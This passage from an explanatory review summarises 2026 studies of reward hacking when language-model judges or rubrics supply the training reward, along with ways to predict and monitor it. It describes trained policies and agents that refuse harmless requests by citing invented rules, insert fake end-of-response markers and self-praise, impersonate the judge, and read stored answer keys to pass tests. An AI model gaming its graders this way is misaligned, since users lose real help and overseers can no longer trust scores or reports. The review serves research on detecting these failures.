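| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Exact rules, no restriction | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Exact rules, KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Exact rules, gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a restriction, training against the judge almost destroyed the 1.5B policy's ability to solve the problems. Both methods prevented this, and gradient regularization worked better. But at both sizes, the best result with the judge was below the result with exact rules and no restriction. For problems with a single number as the answer, these runs give no reason to replace the rules with a judge.

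The KL penalty also lowered the 0.5B policy's accuracy when exact rules supplied the reward, from 52.1% to 44.2%. Holding the policy close to its starting point can therefore reduce accuracy when the reward is already reliable.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the KL penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues tried only one value of β in these experiments. They also tested two learning rates (update step sizes) for gradient regularization and chose the larger, while the KL runs used the smaller. A better-tuned penalty might close some of the 12-point gap for the 1.5B policy.

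Gradient regularization adds little to training time, because most of that time is spent generating responses. In experiments on another set of mathematics problems, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds, while regularization lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. Regularization also allowed a 0.5B policy trained with the 1.5B judge to match one trained with a 4B judge and no restriction.

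The main weakness of gradient regularization is that it could favor a broad region of parameters where reward is high but undeserved. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they did not observe it. A master key that a judge accepts on nearly every question might create such a region, since a policy that always writes it would probably still do so after a small change to its parameters.

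## What happens when the judge scores open-ended work?

When a task has no exact answers, researchers have to check the judge against other judges or people, but a policy may learn to mislead the other judges too. In the main studies from 2026, training against a weak judge raised that judge's scores while stronger judges' scores stalled or fell. Better judges reduced the problem, but in one study the policy learned to fool the stronger judge as well.

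### Small judges trained to imitate a larger one

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are a safer source of reward. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses to a broad mix of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

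Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores. GRPO then rewarded them for scoring close to the gold judge:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

A score three points off earns 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their reasoning and give a valid score, which they had failed to do 5% to 10% of the time.

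The finished judges supplied the reward for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. GRPO trained each policy for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 new requests, with eight responses to each request. The reward was the judge's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, a judge that put 60% on a score of 8 and 40% on a 9 gave a reward of 8.4. The gold judge then scored the policies on 1,000 other requests.

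Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

The 14B judge had looked accurate before it was used in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but penalizes near misses less than large errors. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge 85.9. Yet the policies trained with the 4B judge later earned high scores from the gold judge.

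### Do judges that reason first solve the problem?

The table compares eight of the fine-tuned judges. The last column shows how their policies did when the gold judge scored them.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, copied the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
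| 8B, copied the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, learned to reason through GRPO alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, learned to reason through GRPO alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, copied medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high effort |
| 8B, copied low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |

Three of these judges had an agreement of about 86 but produced three different results. As with master keys, a judge's agreement on ordinary responses did not show how it would perform when a policy trained against it.

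More reasoning helped, at least as measured by the gold judge. The 8B judge averaged 43 reasoning tokens at low effort, 200 at medium effort and 982 at high effort. But judges that learned to reason through GRPO alone, without copying the gold judge, still led to reward hacking.

With rubrics, the non-reasoning 14B judge's agreement rose by about two points, but the policies still exploited the judge. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, and the 14B judge used it both in its own training and when grading the policy. Since the 14B judge gave one overall score, the result doesn't show what would happen if it checked each criterion separately.

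The high scores from the gold judge were also misleading. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 responses from the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule that prohibited them, and praised its own refusal. It also inserted text that falsely marked the end of the response, so that the praise would look like someone else's assessment.

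In a published example, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. Its prompt already included an instruction to give very low scores to responses written to win a high score. The researchers reworded the prompt to target this strategy and added rules to the system message, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a different judge. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and more than four points above Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, which use a different baseline. The policies that started from Qwen models did not score as high.

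The 89.6% already includes a correction for style, which raised this policy's score from 85.6%. Adjusting for features such as length does not expose a response that misleads the judge about what the user asked for.

A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. The policy added requirements that the user had never set and that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own, which counted against the other response. Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one, so the researchers tried it on only one starting model.

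Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are much more effective at producing policies that the gold judge rates highly. A high rating doesn't mean that a policy serves users better. A person who asks for an essay and receives a refusal is worse off than before the training, even if the gold judge gives the refusal a high score.

Small judges that copied the gold judge's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses. They should then score even unusual responses much as the gold judge does, so a response that fools one is likely to fool the other. This would explain why judges that learned to reason through GRPO alone did not produce the same high scores. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because the strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

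The reasoning judge also took a lot of computing power to run, using 32 processors, as many as the policy's own training. This would be easier to justify if people, rather than another language model, had found the resulting responses better.

### When the judge credits something the response lacks

A rubric makes some of these tricks harder because the judge has to look for particular content. A policy can still gain reward without improving if the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured these two problems separately.

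They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge from the Meta and Yale study. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge marked as met now but had not marked as met at the previous check:

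exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

The first two columns of figures below describe the judges before training. Wrong credits are given as a share of all criteria, so they are lower than the false-positive rates would be.

| Field and training judge | Agreement with panel | Wrong credits | Exploitation rate in training | Growth in response length |
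|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% → 65% | 4.1 times |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% → 75% | 2.4 times |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply in both fields, while the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose much less and leveled off. When the medical run was repeated with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

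The exploitation rate can rise even when the number of wrong credits stays the same. Suppose 390 of 1,000 equally weighted new credits are wrong early in training, a rate of 39%. If the policy later has fewer real improvements left to make, it may earn only 600 new credits, of which 390 are still wrong, a rate of 65%.

HealthBench scores suggest that the policy did get worse. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its earlier gain. In the run with GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

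#### Three recurring errors

The study classified 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. They divide fairly evenly into three groups, shown here with invented examples.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the response contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0% | Recommends iron tablets and a repeat blood test | Iron tablets only |
| The judge infers something unstated | 34.6% | States that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy | Advice to see a doctor if pregnant |
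| The match is too loose | 29.4% | Gives the correct starting dose | A general discussion of doses |

The grading prompt included an instruction to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it. Even so, the judge's most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was crediting a response that met one required part but missed another. Splitting such criteria into separate items might therefore help more than repeating the instruction.

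GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret this as a general limitation of rubric grading. However, language models categorized the errors, so some of the similarity may come from how they described and sorted them.

#### How far to trust the panel

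Each member of the panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria but matched human experts less closely, so the panel's verdicts are not strictly gold labels. The researchers measured agreement with experts using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria that experts passed and how well it identifies those they failed.

The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. GPT-OSS-120B therefore graded as well as the panel members by the experts' standard. Its low exploitation rate may come partly from making the same mistakes as the panel.

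GPT-OSS-120B was exploited less successfully in this study than in the Meta and Yale one, where a policy fooled it with refusals. The rubrics are a likely reason. A refusal can earn a high overall score if the judge accepts the invented rule, but it can't easily meet a criterion that requires the name of a drug. The Meta and Yale policies also trained for up to 1,200 steps, compared with 475 for the 7B medical policy, so a longer run with rubrics might still find a way to exploit the judge.

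### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward a worse response. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from before and after the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it did not.

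The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without using the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02.

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including particular content. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that required such content carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about accuracy or things to avoid carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of content criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of accuracy and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

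This imbalance means the policy is likely to gain points by adding content. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for each of nine facts and 10 points for making no false claims. A response that adds two of the facts and one false claim gains 20 points and loses 10. After the first false claim, further ones don't lower the score. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but listing every way it could be wrong or unhelpful is much harder.

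A better judge reduced the decline in the overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Even in the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. First, the prompt for the comparison without a rubric was not neutral, because it told the panel to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one that lists many items and gets several wrong. Second, the scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors, not their rate. A response with two errors should score 5, but one 2.8 times as long with the same error rate would have five or six errors and should score 1. The lower score therefore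 doesn't show that individual claims became less reliable, although more false claims are still worse for a patient.

Human experts would be the best check on which response is more useful. HealthBench can't determine this, because it also grades with rubrics and puts 76.1% of its weight on content that a response should include. This is why the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B could improve on HealthBench while the panel, grading without a rubric, rated it worse.

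### Planting a bias to see when training finds it

Developers have reported similar gaming in their own rubric-based training. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes models writing long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, and proposes rubric criteria to penalize this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mentions other reports of self-praise, a flattering tone and excessive length.

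Such cases are hard to study because an ordinary judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy began to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers choose the bias themselves. It adds a bonus to the judge's ordinary score:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge detects the chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B. The researchers tested four features: certain words, phrases that bless the reader, self-praise and a strict output format. They tested each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight runs.

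Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking. The exceptions were the runs with blessings in VerInstruct and with the strict format in HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that those features were too rare there for the policy to discover the bonus in time.

They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses containing the feature both passed their thresholds. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The table shows the range of results in brackets.

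| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| VerInstruct | Strict format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A response counted as good if its clean score was above 0.5. If self-praise appears in 10% of good responses and 17% of poor ones, the odds ratio is (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.17 / 0.83), or about 0.54.

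Within each set of tasks, hacking began earlier for features with higher odds ratios. The proposed explanation is that ordinary training reinforces features that accompany good responses and discourages those that accompany poor ones. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on three runs per set and doesn't hold across the two sets. The "certain words" feature had the highest odds ratio of all in VerInstruct, yet hacking of that feature began later there than in HealthBench.

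Self-praise appears late in training, so a short test can miss it. A developer who stopped either run after 400 steps and checked for self-praise would have concluded that the judge was safe. The Llama policy in the Meta and Yale study also took hundreds of steps to develop its self-praising strategy.

Once hacking began, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked, Qwen3-4B wrote the strict format correctly in only 66% of trials, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. In the five other runs that led to hacking, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The strict format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

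The size of the bonus may have made so little difference because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which means even a small bonus can produce a large advantage when the responses are otherwise similar.

The hacking also reduced performance on the intended task. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The hacking did not consistently lower scores on Arena-Hard, the benchmark whose scores the refusals inflated. Compared with training without a bonus, the self-praise bonus raised the Arena-Hard score from 8.5 to 10.5 for the policy trained on VerInstruct, but lowered it from 10.6 to 8.5 for the one trained on HealthBench.

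### Noticing the problem during training

The obvious way to detect exploitation is to have stronger judges regrade the responses, but this is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal called the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble those it would write if it could see the rubric. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 questions.
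2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Calculate it again for the same response without the rubric.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average the differences.

If the average log-probability is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write with the rubric.

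In all four main runs, the gap tracked the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. The training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, even with GPT-4o-mini, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop training.

Choosing a better stopping point improved the panel reward only slightly in these runs, however. For the three policy sizes trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the peak of the training reward left the panel reward 0.45% to 1.81% below its best value, compared with at most 0.13% when stopping at the peak of the gap. The gap is more useful as a warning that training has stopped helping than as a way to repair a poor reward.

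It also can't show what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy with responses written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept moving towards zero through the last checkpoint, although the panel rated the final policy about a point worse overall when grading without the rubric.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested a different method, in which a language-model agent searches the training records for signs of hacking. The agent has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores or the planted bonus. It compares early responses with late ones to look for a feature that has become more common, then narrows down the training step at which the increase began.

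The agent, using Qwen3.5-plus, estimated when hacking began in the six hacked runs with an average error of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had an average error of 33 steps with the same model and 46 with Claude Opus. Most of Opus's error came from one run, in which it placed the onset at step 121 instead of 301. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

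It makes sense that comparing early and late responses works better, since a single polite or well-formatted response doesn't look suspicious. But this result comes only from runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge's biases may produce several smaller changes at once.

### A prompt that learned the judge's keywords

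Like reinforcement learning, software that rewrites a prompt to earn a higher score can exploit a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a September report from a developer of systems that review contracts and code, describes one such optimizer. It worked on the prompt of an agent that flags problems in contracts and explains them, and a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers.

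The optimizer's new prompt made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favored. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying problems. The agent's underlying model never changed, so optimizing prompts alone can cause the same problem as training a policy.

Wahi separately tuned a judge that rated code quality. The judge matched the reference scores exactly on 12 of the 15 code directories used for tuning (80%), but on only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If the full set includes the tuning sample, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

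The lower figure is probably due in part to overfitting to the small sample, but the labels also differ. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match the engineers scored the rest, so the lower figure mostly measures agreement with another model.

Four rounds of making the judge's rubric stricter did not improve agreement, which stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% on the full set, compared with 46.3% for the original prompt. Asking the judge to write its reasons before the score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That gain reflects agreement on only five more directories in a single run, but reasoning first was also the safest remedy in Soumik's larger tests.

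The code around a judge can be exploited too. In an early version of the system, an optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any scores, so the software gave everything the default score of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

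Wahi's most useful safeguard came from a faulty test case that required the agent to report an ordinary period as a serious violation. No honest review would do this, but some agents passed because they had found stored copies of the expected answers. They scored 100% on the 47 cases, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases and treats any pass as a sign of cheating. A developer could do the same in reinforcement learning by adding a few prompts whose rubrics no honest response can satisfy, excluding them from the policy's updates, and investigating any response that earns full marks.

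## Can the flaw that training will exploit be predicted?

In small experiments on mathematics, researchers could usually predict before training which of a judge's known flaws the policy would exploit first. Their predictions of when exploitation would begin were rougher, and the method does not cover flaws that nobody has listed.

### Exposure

A flaw affects training only if the policy writes the response that triggers it and the judge accepts that response. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step:

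exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses per step. The propensity, p, is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern.

Suppose a training step has 256 responses. A pattern that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1 rewards. A pattern that the policy writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears. Each reward makes the pattern more common, so an early lead tends to grow.

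Tests with planted errors, summarized by Gupta and Joshi, fit this account. A verifier error triggered by "python" cut the policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With an error triggered by the opener "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time. If the policy solves about 85% of problems, exploiting an error that occurs half the time earns less reward on average than trying to solve the problem.

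### Planting patterns in the policy

To test whether exposure predicts exploitation, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B against seven judges that had the reference answer. They tracked 14 patterns that contain no answer, such as "{", "Thought process:", fake system messages and bare claims of correctness.

On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, which gives a total exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted them all. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before GRPO. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. They made three versions of the policy this way, and each pattern replaced 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third.

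The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, and three of them had no planted patterns. The judge's verdict was the only reward. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 other problems twice, and a hidden rule-based checker supplied the gold label. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of outputs that used it and were wrong but judged correct was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests.

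Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table compares three ways to predict which pattern would be exploited first. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC values cover the 24 runs with the four main judges.

| Score | Correctly named the first pattern | AUC |
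|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

FPR alone separates dangerous patterns from harmless ones well. Exposure helps most when a judge has several serious flaws and the developer wants to know which one the policy will exploit. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern the policy exploited had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

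The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was no help. Treating less accurate judges as riskier gave an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they start from only three versions of the policy. Each version had its own set of planted doses, so the same propensities recur across judges.

Exposure also helps explain why Huang and colleagues saw a policy exploit their fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate model it came from. The fine-tuned verifier accepts "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepts them on 13% and 37%. In the new experiment's runs on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one of three. Of the original verifier's three runs, only the exploited one had a pattern whose exposure passed 1.92, the lowest level at which exploitation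 occurred in the main runs.

### Predictions made before training

The strongest evidence comes from ten further runs, for which Lyu and colleagues recorded a predicted winner and a time window in advance. In six runs, they planted only two patterns, together 3.0% or 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one winner and either FPR or propensity predicted the other.

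In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair, with propensity × FPR in brackets after each exposure.

| Judge | Exploited first | Other planted pattern | Predicted step (90% window) | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority: 3.33 (2.13% × 61%) | Claim of a proof: 1.35 (0.59% × 90%) | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
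| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 4.33 (2.46% × 69%) | "Thought process:": 1.46 (0.66% × 86%) | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof: 3.23 (1.40% × 90%) | Fake system message: 1.43 (1.87% × 30%) | 84 (45–158) | 60 |

The predicted step comes from a curve fitted to the 12 earlier runs:

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

Doubling the exposure therefore roughly halves the time until exploitation. All six onsets fell inside their predicted windows, but the windows are wide, and the latest step in each is about 3.5 times the earliest. Every onset also came earlier than the formula's point prediction, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so the formula overestimated how long a developer would have to react.

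The other four runs repeated earlier ones but used a rule to block one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in three of them, and FPR alone did so in none. Where the rule blocked the pattern exploited in the original run, training exploited another pattern only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, all on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It did not occur in any of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times, although some patterns in those runs had exposures as high as 9.4.

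Much of this difference arises because GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others in its group. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of √(7(1 − q) / 8q). Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7.

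A rejected response also has a negative advantage, so a pattern grows only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response. Lyu and colleagues express this in a second score:

expected advantage = p × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. A pattern with an FPR of 60% has a positive score on the hard problems (q₀ = 20%) and a slightly negative one on the easy problems (q₀ = 64%). This score also correctly predicted the first pattern in all 12 main runs, and its AUC was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The AUC improved mostly because this score is lower for patterns on easy problems.

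The same calculation explains the one wrong prediction in the blocked runs. The judge accepted the predicted pattern, a fake system message, on 30% of problems, but it accepted 26% of all responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

The two sets of problems also had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect. But Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result. When the policy could alter its own verifier, hacking succeeded most readily if legitimate reward was scarce.

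GRPO gets no training signal from problems that the policy always solves, so developers tend to include problems near the limit of its ability. A trick also gets the largest advantage on these problems.

### When another pattern takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first pattern the policy exploits. In six runs, the policy later exploited another pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first.

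Suppose a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time has spread to nearly every response. The average reward is then about 0.61, so the pattern no longer earns more than average. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time still does, as long as the policy occasionally writes it. In one run, the policy began to exploit "Thought process:" only ten steps after it began to exploit "{", despite a starting exposure of 1.46, and "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by step 300. In another run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the policy's responses, and the first pattern stayed dominant.

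A developer should therefore fix flaws with a high FPR even if their exposure is low. Exposure shows which flaw is most urgent, but a flaw the policy rarely triggers at first can still dominate by the end of the run.

### What sets the speed and depth

An empty response is easy to recognize and count. Without a reference answer, a judge can also accept a complete solution that contains a mistake. Haosen Wang studied this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using 12 policy-judge pairs on GSM8K problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion.

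Wang measured the depth of hacking as the share of the judge's initial resistance that training removed:

depth = (FPR − initial FPR) / (1 − initial FPR)

If a judge accepts 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% later, the depth is (0.86 − 0.27) / 0.73, or about 0.81. The table gives the average depth over steps 101 to 150 for seven of the pairs. AUC is the probability, measured before training, that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

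| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | True accuracy, start → step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
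| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs where it was recorded, but accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than four points in any pair, a change within the margin of error.

To check whether the judge was responsible, Wang repeated the training with the gold label as the reward. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.5 to 5.9, so its flat accuracy may be due more to the short training run than to the judges.

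Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, but this was misleading. The policy sampled its answers with some randomness during training, but always took the most likely next token on the held-out test. Wang checked four of those 11 pairs and found that training had mostly made the random samples more like the answers that were already most likely under the policy.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally hacked less. Across all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.94 to −0.14. The judge's size predicted the depth of hacking less well, since the depths with the same policy were 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 for the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

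This is compatible with the earlier result that a judge's accuracy does not predict exploitation, because the flaws are different. In Wang's experiment, the policy fooled the judges with ordinary-looking solutions. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 used a wrong method, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the problem. AUC measures how well a judge detects this kind of mistake. Few or none of the answers used to calculate it are a lone "{", so it doesn't measure whether the judge would accept one.

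### Does it matter whether the judge is weaker than the policy?

Views differ on whether the pace of hacking depends on the difference in ability between policy and judge or only on the judge's own quality. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) take the first view in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, writing that the problem worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. The dispute matters in practice because a developer who uses last year's model to train this year's will usually have a judge weaker than the policy.

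Kenton and colleagues trained a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no reference answer. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 66%, and soon exceeded it. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses included text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

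The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, and hacking came sooner. But these changes made the judge worse and also widened the gap, so both accounts predict the result.

Wang tried to separate them by comparing judge-policy pairs with different gaps. If the gap determines how quickly hacking develops, hacking should take at least as long to develop when the judge has a larger lead over its policy. The table shows the estimated number of steps before hacking reached a given depth.

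| Policy | Judge | Judge size / policy size | Steps to depth 0.3 | Steps to depth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.3 | 17.4 | 25.8 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 44.8 | 89.9 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.1 | 14.0 | 19.4 |
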